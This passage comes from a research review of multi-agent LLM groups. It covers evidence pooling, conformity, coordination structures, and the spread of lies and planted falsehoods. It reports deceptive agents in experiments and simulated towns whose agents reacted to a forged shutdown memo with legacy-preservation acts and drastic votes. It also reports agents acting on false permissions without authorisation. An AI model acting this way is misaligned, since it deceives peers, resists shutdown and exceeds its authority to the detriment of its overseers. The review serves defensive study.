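In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the design for AI agents. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and a driveway and footpaths lead up to North Hill. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths.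 North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice.

Each agent also has one private fact. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. The river level matters mainly because of the dam, just as serial numbers matter because of production dates.

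The team first tested people and GPT-4.1 on three tasks of this kind, then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

| Group | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

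Discussion helped, but it recovered less than half of what the agents could have achieved with all the facts. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67.1% of the time after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. Models that did well alone with all the facts did not reliably do well in groups.

The 30.1% does not measure how often AI groups succeed in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. The tasks were therefore selected to have a large gap in accuracy between agents with all the facts and agents with only a share. The informative result is that ordinary discussion closed little of that gap.

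#### Where the process fails

A group can fail because its members do not mention their private facts or because they cannot combine the facts others mention. To find out which, the team changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange selected facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
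| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once every agent knew all the facts, both models nearly always found the right answer, so the main problem was getting agents to share what they knew. Agents in the weaker groups quickly agreed on East Town before anyone had mentioned the truck or the fire. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro more often remarked that a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

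The exchange procedure in the third row is the most useful result for groups without a hub. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The agents need only a common rule, and nobody has to tell them that their information differs. The improvement may look larger than it is, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly on these 18 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was right 55% of the time on the full set.

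Just asking agents to share information worked less well. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussions did not reliably raise accuracy, which was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20.

Appointing a dissenter had opposite effects on different models. Instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, perhaps because its agents were already sharing the facts and the dissenter only hindered them. Testing a dissenter on the specific model would show whether it helps.

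Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% for three agents to 2.3% for seven. But each group size had its own tasks, with only five for each of the three largest sizes, so the larger groups may have had harder problems.

Full disclosure is easy when each agent has one private fact, but the insurer's agent has thousands of claims files. It would have to choose what to send, and the exchange procedure includes no guidance on what to look for.

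### What to keep from a long discussion

Somebody who has to act on a long discussion may read only a shortened version. One rule for shortening it, suggested by hidden profiles, is to keep the facts that the fewest agents mentioned, since groups tend to overlook those. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They had agents state all their facts, compressed the discussion into a short memory, and gave only that memory to another copy of the model, which made the decision.

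On HiddenBench, a small Qwen model made the right decision 88% of the time with a memory that kept the rarest facts first, compared with 51% with a written summary. It scored 91% with a memory that held only the private facts and 6% with one that held only the shared facts. Hidden-profile tasks are designed to make rare facts useful, so the test could not show whether rarity itself is a good guide to a fact's usefulness.

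The team therefore built a new benchmark, CrossProfile, which keeps the facts in a scenario the same but varies which agents know them. Each of its 60 scenarios has five facts that support the best option, four irrelevant facts, and three decoys, which are true and relevant but favour a worse option. For each of these three types, either all agents know every fact or each fact is known to only one agent. This gives eight versions of each scenario, or 480 tasks.

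| What the memory kept first | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The rarest facts | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Facts chosen at random | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Facts relevant to the decision | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Everything, with no length limit | 73.1% | 72.6% |

Across all versions, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing at random. Keeping relevant facts did better on average, but in the hidden-profile version it scored 20 to 32 points lower than keeping the rarest, because decoys are relevant too. In one scenario, a supplier never failed an electrical safety inspection, but customers who needed urgent repairs waited nine days for a response. A memory that keeps only the inspection record is accurate but misleading. Imel and colleagues found that decisions depended on the balance of favourable and unfavourable facts in memory, whichever rule had selected them.

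The deciding model also gave too much weight to facts that more agents held, which it could see because each fact in the memory carried a label listing its holders. In the hidden-profile version, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The extra weight was a mistake because the experimenters had given everyone the same sentence. It would have been reasonable if several agents had each observed the fact separately. A label that names the original source, as in Xu's system, therefore seems safer than a list of everyone who knows the fact.

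When the agents discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, no memory rule beat another. The complete transcript led to worse decisions than no notes, which suggests that the agents had repeated the misleading shared facts and left out the useful private ones. No rule for shortening a discussion can restore a fact that nobody mentioned. The detailed results come mostly from two small models, and stronger models may make better use of a transcript. The answer key also counts all relevant facts equally, but the deciding model was never told this.

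### Choosing who speaks next

If agents don't volunteer what they know, a controller can ask them. In Babu, Kaur and colleagues' *Consilience* (2026), the controller asks all agents for their current probabilities after every message. It also measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group is growing confident without good reason.

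The controller then chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply new evidence, or share facts after a period of silence. For a challenge or an explanation, it calls on the agent whose belief differs most from the group's average. For evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is most likely to have something left to say. The controller adds no facts and does not answer the question.

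On HiddenBench, groups that spoke in a fixed order were right about 26% of the time, averaged over 12 models. With a controller that followed simple fixed thresholds, they were right 83% of the time. Agents that received all the facts and answered without discussion were right 70% of the time. The controlled groups could do better because a model that has all the facts may not use them properly, and a discussion can bring the facts up one by one. On a second set of tasks about group travel, even fixed-order discussion beat full information, 50% to 37%, and the threshold controller reached 65%.

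Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the controller's option of calling on a quiet agent to share facts. That is encouraging for groups without a hub, because agents could agree among themselves that whoever has spoken least goes next. But the experiments did not test such a rule. The controller saw every agent's probabilities and directed the whole discussion, so it was a limited hub.

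The method also uses past discussions to set a threshold for a statistical guarantee. With a chosen probability, say 90%, the controller's next request will fall short of the best available request by no more than that threshold. But "best" means best by the controller's own score for how the discussion is going, which doesn't measure whether the group gets the right answer. The guarantee covers only one round at a time, and checking a request takes extra computation because it means playing out all the alternatives. For the same 12 models, the threshold controller averaged 83.0% accuracy with this check, hardly different from the 82.4% it averaged without it.

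### Following the majority

An honest agent can also abandon a right answer because others disagree. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the answers and reasons of five peers and asked it to make the final decision. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

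When all five peers tried to answer correctly, the deciding agent did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. The experimenters also instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but accuracy collapsed once there were three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly susceptible.

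Switching to the peers' answer is partly reasonable. Suppose the deciding agent starts with the right answer and trusts each of its five peers as much as itself. If three peers disagree with it and two agree, the count is tied at three to three. If four disagree, it is outnumbered four to two, and switching is the sensible choice. But the agent is wrong to treat its peers as independent. Honest models often share errors, so three of five could easily be wrong together without anyone lying.

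The deciding agent was also influenced by features that have little to do with truth. Ko and colleagues found that a single wrong peer did more damage when its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Wrong peers that ran on more capable models were also more persuasive. In an honest group, a long-winded agent could outweigh one that states the decisive fact in a sentence. However, the wrong peers in the experiment were trying to mislead, and honest mistakes may be less convincing.

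#### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Conformity can produce agreement even when there is no correct answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in the preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again. Nobody told the agents to agree. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reported on the study in August 2026, just after it appeared in the journal *Science Advances*.

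For nearly all the models, one formula described the probability that an agent picks the first option:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead, meaning the number of agents that favour it minus the number that favour the other, divided by the group size. The number β, which the team calls the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent has a 60% chance of picking that option, which matches the option's current share, so the lead does not grow. With β = 3, the chance is 77%, and a small lead grows quickly.

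The whole group agrees within a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a size beyond which its groups stop reaching agreement. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size in the study. The time measured for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents to agree comes from a single run, and all these models are now old.

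*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for the limits. In its re-analysis, agents recognised a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, at any group size, but got worse at recognising a narrow one as the group grew. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in simple counting tasks when the lists got longer, so the cause remains uncertain.

The agents did nothing wrong by following the majority, since neither option was better. Agents in an information cascade override their own evidence, but these agents had none. The important result for pooling is that a chance lead can grow until a thousand agents agree, so their unanimity alone is no evidence that they are right. As Öz points out, the experiment also left out memory, rewards and unequal information, so it does not show that such groups can cooperate on real work.

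### A hub or direct messages

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups with a hub to peer-to-peer groups on six kinds of multi-step work, such as searching the web or repairing software. They ran 260 configurations, combining up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements. All arrangements had the same limit on total steps, so each member of a group had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

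| Task | One agent | Peer-to-peer group | Group with a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in a Minecraft setting | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

The kind of task mattered far more than whether the group had a hub. Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. Planning in Minecraft is hard to divide. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished. The group with a hub used up steps on coordination by assigning one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could see, and a third to craft the wall.

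Peer-to-peer groups did better than groups with a hub on three of the five tasks in the table, but by at most about five points. On the sixth kind of work, command-line tasks, a hub reduced success from 34.4% to 27.8%. By the team's measure, coordination added similar amounts to the work of a single agent, 263% in peer-to-peer groups and 285% in groups with a hub.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The peer-to-peer result on office tasks is an exception to this tendency.

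#### How much a hub contains errors

The study's error figures seem to favour a hub. The team used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. This "error amplification" was 17.2 for agents that worked independently, 7.8 for peer-to-peer groups, 5.1 for groups that combined a hub with direct messages, and 4.4 for groups with only a hub. The groups with a hub had lower figures because a hub can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result.

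Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for a single agent, so they failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. In the independent arrangement, a program joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or holding a vote, so these figures are not evidence against voting.

Error amplification also had no statistically significant effect on success (p = 0.658) in the team's own regression, which controlled for other features such as efficiency and overhead. The hub's lower error amplification may reflect real checking, but the study gives little reason to expect this to improve results.

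A hub can make a group less accurate than a single agent. In one arrangement in Choi and colleagues' debate experiments, a central agent combined the others' answers after every round. With the Qwen model, this arrangement's average accuracy was at most 66.7%, compared with 72.1% for a single agent and 70.5% to 73.8% for peer-to-peer debate. The central agent was no more capable than the others, yet they all depended on its judgment.

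The agents in both of these comparisons could all see the same question or look up the same information, and they divided work or compared answers. The four agents in the bicycle case would instead start with different files. On HiddenBench, which is closer to that case, the exchange procedure reached 73% to 80% without a hub, and Consilience averaged 83% with one. The models and tasks differed, so the figures don't show which method is better, but they do indicate that a hub isn't needed to bring out private evidence.

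## Experiments: groups with a deceptive member or a planted falsehood

A procedure that gets agents to share private evidence also gives them a chance to lie. If the manufacturer's agent falsely says that the March cells passed a second test, the other three agents cannot check this against the manufacturer's files. The more seriously they take each other's private facts, the more likely they are to believe the false claim.

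### One lying witness

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, measured how much damage one such lie does. Their test, TIDE, has 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each play one character and know only what that character saw.

In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Amelia and Lucas each saw only their own move. Ella saw where the turnip started and Amelia's move. Mason saw where it started, left, and came back in time to see Hannah's move. Hannah saw her own move and Lucas's. No agent can be sure where the turnip ended up, because even Lucas doesn't know whether somebody moved it again after he left. Together, though, Amelia, Lucas and Mason can reconstruct the whole path, and every story has a group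 of three agents that can do this.

Each agent first answers privately from its own evidence and may answer "unknown". It then reads the others' testimony and answers again. Three rounds of public discussion follow, with a private answer after each. Yan and colleagues ran every story twice with each of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5. In one run all five agents were honest, and in the other an agent that had seen the last move lied. One liar, Hannah, admits that Lucas put the turnip in the pantry but invents a later move back to the bottle. Instead of inventing a move, other liars claimed to have seen the object later than they really had, or presented an old report as the latest one.

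The table shows the outcome after the last round, excluding the liar's vote. A majority means at least three of the other four agents.

| Outcome | All honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| No agreed location | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Grok 4.5 did best of the three models when all agents were honest and worst when one agent lied, so being good at pooling evidence did not protect it from deception.

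Most of the damage occurred when agents read the testimony, before discussion began. Before reading any, over three quarters of agents answered "unknown" and no group had a correct majority. Immediately afterward, about 62% of the honest groups had a correct majority, compared with 12% of the groups with a liar. That gap was 85% of the final one. Three rounds of discussion then raised the honest groups' share to 72.5%. In the groups with a liar, discussion raised the share with a correct majority by only two percentage points, while the share with a false majority rose from 27.5% to 43.3%, as agents that had been unsure mostly settled on the lie.

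A second, honest agent had also seen the last move, so the truth was available throughout. The three remaining agents cited both witnesses about equally often. By the last round, however, they adopted the liar's conclusion in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%.

This doesn't mean that lies are generally more convincing than true statements. The liar always named the object's second-to-last location, and in every story one or two honest agents had last seen it there. Mason, for instance, had watched Hannah put the turnip in the bottle and never saw Lucas take it out, so his honest report seemed to support Hannah's lie.

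The 14.2% is also a harsh measure. The agents knew that at most one of them was unreliable, and Yan and colleagues built the stories so that, under this condition, exactly two explanations fitted the testimony. Either Hannah was unreliable and the turnip was in the pantry, or Lucas was unreliable and it was in the bottle. Only Lucas, who knew that he was honest, had grounds to choose between them. For the other three, "unknown" was the justified answer, so the groups that failed to agree did better than the results suggest, and the real failures were the 43.3% that agreed on the wrong place.

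#### After the liar leaves

Yan and colleagues repeated the stories with GPT-5.5 but removed the key witness before the discussion. When the witness left without testifying, the other four still had enough evidence and found the truth in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When the witness left after making one false statement, the share of runs with a correct majority fell to about 31%, close to the result when the witness stayed and argued.

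In the averaging models, a stubborn agent wins by repeating itself round after round. Here, most of the liar's influence came from a single statement, which honest agents then repeated. In the last round, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 of those adopted its conclusion. When the liar stayed in the discussion, more agents cited the lie and fewer relied on the true testimony alone, but the final vote changed little.

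#### Observers without evidence

In another variation, three extra agents with no evidence of their own joined the groups with a liar. When these observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the four honest participants, and a correct majority in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants. When the observers took part in the discussion, false majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too.

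The observers cited both witnesses but seldom sided with either. Unlike Mason, they had no old sighting that seemed to confirm the lie, but they also had nothing that could refute it. Both accounts fitted the record equally well, so more careful reading could only lead them to "unknown". Adding neutral agents is therefore useful where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The bicycle owners would still need someone to find out whether the cells had passed.

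#### How far the result carries

The liar was one of only two witnesses to the decisive move, so we can learn little from the experiment about lies from less important members. All five agents in a group ran on the same model and may have found the same lie convincing, whereas a mixed group might have included one that doubted it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 ran with low reasoning effort, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with none. More reasoning might well have helped agents notice that two accounts were possible and turned false answers into uncertain ones, but Mason still could not have worked out which witness was lying.

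In one respect the agents had it easier than most groups, because their instructions warned them that one source might be unreliable.

### A forged memo in seven simulated towns

The TIDE discussions lasted three rounds, but Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents, watched false information spread for days. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the experiment, which began on 29 June 2026 with eight identical simulated towns of ten agents each. In each of seven towns, all the agents ran on one model, and the eighth town mixed several. The agents could talk, vote, transfer money and read the real daily news. Most towns ran for 16 days, but the agents in the Grok town ran out of energy and shut down on the fourth day.

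On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo in the name of the town's administration. It claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. Inc. Russia reports that no town checked the memo before acting on it. Techno-Science reports only that some agents in every affected world acted or published before they checked.

The milder version fits the DeepSeek town better. Several agents there investigated the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to publish a correction, and by then their town had based further discussion on the invented threat. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed an act to preserve its legacy. Over the next five days it adopted several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank,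 though the memo may not have caused all of them.

In an earlier attack in the same towns, the researchers sent messages that contained or linked to harmful instructions. Agents in all seven towns recognised the danger and warned the others, but a few agents saved the material in long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended, which a check right after the attack would have missed.

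*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) mentions another case, in which agents believed false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" a member of their group.

Emergence ran each town only once, so the timings show what can happen but not how often. They don't justify ranking DeepSeek's agents above Claude's.

### Agents that publish and reread a falsehood

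Yu, Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026). They compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They were partly motivated by a Chinese investigation into paid services that filled the web with articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, which several AI assistants then recommended.

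In the main experiment, one agent (the fabricator) promotes an invented claim to five honest agents, for example that a company has released a product that does not exist. In each of ten rounds, an honest agent does four things:

1. It searches a simulated web and reads the top three pages.
2. It combines these with its neighbours' messages and its own memory, and then accepts the claim, rejects it or remains uncertain.
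3. It writes a summary of what it has read and concluded into its memory.
4. If it accepts the claim, it publishes an article in support, which the others can find in the next round.

The team tested 540 false claims on ten models. The table gives the results for five of the models, averaged over three patterns of links between the agents.

| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds |
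|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Rearranging the links made little difference for most models, since every agent could search the same web.

Some of this acceptance is reasonable. Before the fabricator started, the team made sure that no page mentioned the invented thing, so the agents later found only pages that supported the claim. A careful reader who found several articles about a new wristband would have no better evidence. But a lack of contrary pages does not justify accepting impossible claims, and the four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of those, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible ones.

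Accepting a claim also affected what the agents did later. Sina's *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026) reports a follow-up in which the honest agents had to recommend three items in a category. The invented item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of the answers, depending on the model and whether the agents searched again.

To see whether the false belief would fade, Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator at the fifth round but left its articles online and the agents' memories intact. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility in both small models tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Nothing in the simulated web contradicted the claim, so the agents had no new reason to drop it. The result shows that a false belief can persist after its source is silenced, but not that agents keep believing a falsehood when they see contrary evidence.

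### Three mechanisms

A group of agents can come to accept a falsehood in three ways. They may believe a false witness, count repetitions of a claim as new evidence, or store the claim in memory and later retrieve it as a fact.

TIDE gives the clearest evidence of belief in a false witness, because one statement from a witness that then left was enough to produce it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect also came from agents believing the fabricator in the first place, rather than from repetition. Each agent that accepted the claim added another article in its favour, but acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything. Using five fabricators instead of one raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%.

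Treating repetitions of one report as separate evidence is a form of double counting. Suppose the insurer's agent gives a 20% chance that the March cells passed a second test, and a report that they passed is five times as likely if they did as if they didn't. One report raises the chance to 56%, but three copies of it, counted as independent reports, raise it to 97%.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested something similar with agents that keep a memory of who may authorise what. In a purchasing task, a new permission had replaced an old one, and later messages sometimes restated the old one. The agents recorded a false permission in 0.5% of cases without restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. They seem to have mistaken a restatement for a new decision, which the paper identifies as the most common cause of these errors in purchasing.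 If they had been adding up repetitions, four restatements should have caused more errors than two.

The same experiments connect false memories with unauthorised actions. With one form of memory, 25.9% of purchasing cases left a false permission on record, and agents acted without authorisation in 26.6%. The two rates were within a percentage point of each other in finance and cybersecurity too. So an agent that trusts its own notes can do harm without anyone lying to it at the time. The Emergence agent that returned to a malicious link after 46 hours is another example. The persistence test by Yu and colleagues is weaker evidence about memory, because the fabricator's articles were still online and the agents could have found them again.

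### Four remedies

The table sets out what each remedy could do against each mechanism in principle, and whether anyone has tried it.

| Remedy | False witness | Repetition | Stored falsehood | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to its first source | Shows who said it, but not whether it is true | Stops double counting if the labels survive | Shows which entries to remove | Partly |
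| Require independent confirmation | Stops a lone liar | Stops it if the group recognises copies | Keeps the claim out of memory | Partly |
| Keep dissent on record | Warns readers of a conflict | Shows that the copies do not amount to agreement | Makes later correction easier | Only indirectly |
| Expire unverified claims | Limits how long the lie lasts | Fails if each copy restarts the clock | Removes the entry in time | No, only proposed |

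#### Tracing claims to their source

Tracing depends on source labels like those in Xu's system, which agents have to keep when they pass a claim on. TIDE had a strict version of this, in which each piece of testimony had an identifier and every public statement had to cite the testimony or earlier statements behind it. A witness's summary of its own testimony did not count as a further witness. An agent could therefore trace any claim about the bottle back to Hannah, and the second-round instructions told agents to check whether their sources were independent, but the lie still prevailed. The labels were clearly not enough, though the experiment can't show whether they reduced the damage because it had no version without them. An agent that traces three reports of a passed test to one manufacturer lowers its confidence from 97% back to 56%, but it still believes a lie.

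Yan and colleagues used the citations to measure how far each claim had travelled. Among agents that relied on only one of the two witnesses, the false claim was on average 2.66 steps from its source by the last round, and the true claim 1.33 steps. They suggest that observers became cautious because they went back to the original testimony. The observers' average distance from the sources did fall in the second round, from 1.9 steps to 0.87, but part of that drop may come from missing citations. A direct citation counts as one step and no citation as zero, so an average below one means that some observers left out at least one of the testimonies.

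Tracing is more useful once a group has caught a liar. The group can then use it to find and remove everything that depends on that agent's claims, and a reputation system such as MiniRep can give the agent less weight. In the procurement memories, a label that distinguished decisions from restatements would address the error directly, provided the agent writing the memory applied it correctly.

#### Independent confirmation

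In the turnip story, suppose the group accepts a move only if two witnesses report it. When everyone is honest, Hannah and Lucas both report the last move and the group gets the right answer. If Hannah falsely adds that the turnip was then moved back to the bottle, the group rejects her claim because nobody confirms it. The group still has to recognise that Mason's earlier sighting of the turnip in the bottle does not confirm a later move.

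That is difficult to automate. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for what may enter a memory that several agents share. Falsehoods got in whether the rule relied on agreement between sources, consistency with existing memories, or the authority of the source. The form of a claim's second source affected whether it was admitted more than the claim's truth did. In an open network, a Sybil attacker could also supply as many supporting sources as the rule requires.

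Requiring confirmation can also exclude useful evidence when all the agents are honest. When the key witness in TIDE left without testifying, only one witness to the last move remained, and the group still found the truth 77.5% of the time. A strict two-witness rule would have discarded the remaining witness's testimony. In a hidden profile, only one agent holds each decisive fact, so the same rule would exclude the facts the group needs. The battery group could instead ask for confirmation that does not depend on a second agent with the same knowledge, such as the laboratory's own report of the test.

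#### Dissent on record

The honest witness in TIDE was in effect a dissenter on record. Most members eventually had both testimonies, but fewer than 45% of the members who had both voted for the truth.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a case in which dissent was correct and explicit. Two agents, Nuri and Vale, were responding to a computer break-in. Nuri's records showed that the intruder was on one machine, but Vale, who was in charge, had isolated another. Nuri objected, but Vale refused to change the target and told Nuri to note the conflict in a separate record. Nuri's report described the right machine in its text, but the field for the isolated machine still contained the wrong one, so anyone who read only that field would not have learned of the disagreement.

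A record of dissent can therefore help an investigator afterwards even if it doesn't change the decision. Dissent would have more effect if an unresolved objection blocked the action until somebody answered it, but a liar could then block a correct decision just as easily. None of these experiments compared a group that kept objections on record with one that did not.

#### Expiry

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots, lists expiry of old entries, quarantine for new ones and rollback of poisoned ones among the mechanisms that long-term memory still needs. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) also calls for expiry, and leaves open how to undo a compromised memory without destroying the useful things the agent has learned.

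A one-day expiry limit on claims might have stopped the Emergence agent from reopening its link after 46 hours. It would have done little in Yu and colleagues' network, where agents that accepted the claim published a new article every round. To work there, the limit would have to be counted from a claim's first statement instead of its latest copy, which requires tracing the claim to its origin. The limit would also delete true claims that nobody had found time to verify, such as the repair firm's report of a scorched connector.

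### Correcting a claim after it has spread

Yu and colleagues tested four other defences. Two applied from the start, and two began in the sixth round, after the fabricator had stopped.

| Defence | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Official label on the original web pages | 83.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
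| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% |

The official labels probably failed because the labelled pages did not mention the invented thing and so could not contradict the claim. The refuting articles and the correction, which did contradict it, were far more effective. Their effect is also the best evidence that the agents could revise their conclusions when they had a reason to.

Articles that refute a claim need no hub, since any agent that knows the claim is false can publish one. The more effective correction needs a sender that can reach every agent and already knows the claim is false. Such a sender resembles the limited hub that only checks contributions, and the role carries a good deal of power. All 540 claims were false, so the experiment did not test how many agents would abandon a true belief after a mistaken correction. The forged memo in the Emergence towns also reached every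 agent at once in the name of an authority, and agents in all seven towns acted on it.

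## Field observations: open networks of AI agents

The researchers in these experiments had planted the falsehoods themselves, so they could count how many agents believed them. On an open network, strangers bring their own agents for their own reasons, and nobody has a list of which claims are true. Field data can show what agents do when real money or attention is at stake, how a network behaves with a hundred thousand members, and how people use it in ways its designers never planned. But the data rarely show whether a group's belief was true, they lack a control group, and a person may be operating an account that claims to be an AI agent.

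### Whether agents on Moltbook answer each other

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It looks like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. The program has the agent download a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it at intervals of half an hour to several hours, depending on the settings.

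*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Nearly 60% of the posts received no comments. When a post did receive comments, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds. In 85.6% of the threads, nobody replied to a comment. The table compares some of these results with figures the paper cites from studies of human platforms.

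| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who comment in their own threads | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Contacts that the other party returns | 3.3% | 22% (Twitter), 30–60% (other communities) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

The comparison is rough. The Twitter figure, for example, counts people who follow each other, while the Moltbook figure counts agents that comment on each other's posts. Although the team's crawler revisited 7,243 busy threads to collect them in full, it also missed some nested replies, so the true share of flat threads may be somewhat lower.

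Other samples show similar patterns. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) studied 232,000 posts from the first 12 days in *The Moltbook Files* and found a median wait of 34 seconds for the first comment, with few replies to replies. Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 93.8% of comments in a 14-day sample answered the original post directly. These samples overlap, so they confirm the counts, but they all come from one site in its first weeks.

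A quick comment could still be useful. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that most were not, because comments shared few words with the posts above them. They give the overlap as 0.69% in one passage and 3.2% in another. But even a relevant comment can score low on this measure, which divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words across both. If a post has 120 different words, a comment has 40, and five appear in both, the overlap is 5/155, or 3.2%. A relevant comment that mentioned the March cells, the connector and the charger could easily score that low.

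### Whether they correct or learn from each other

The evidence about correction is stronger. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates to classify how each comment related to its post. They found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%. The model may have missed polite disagreement, which is unlike the debates it was trained on, but disagreement would still be rare unless the model missed a great deal of it.

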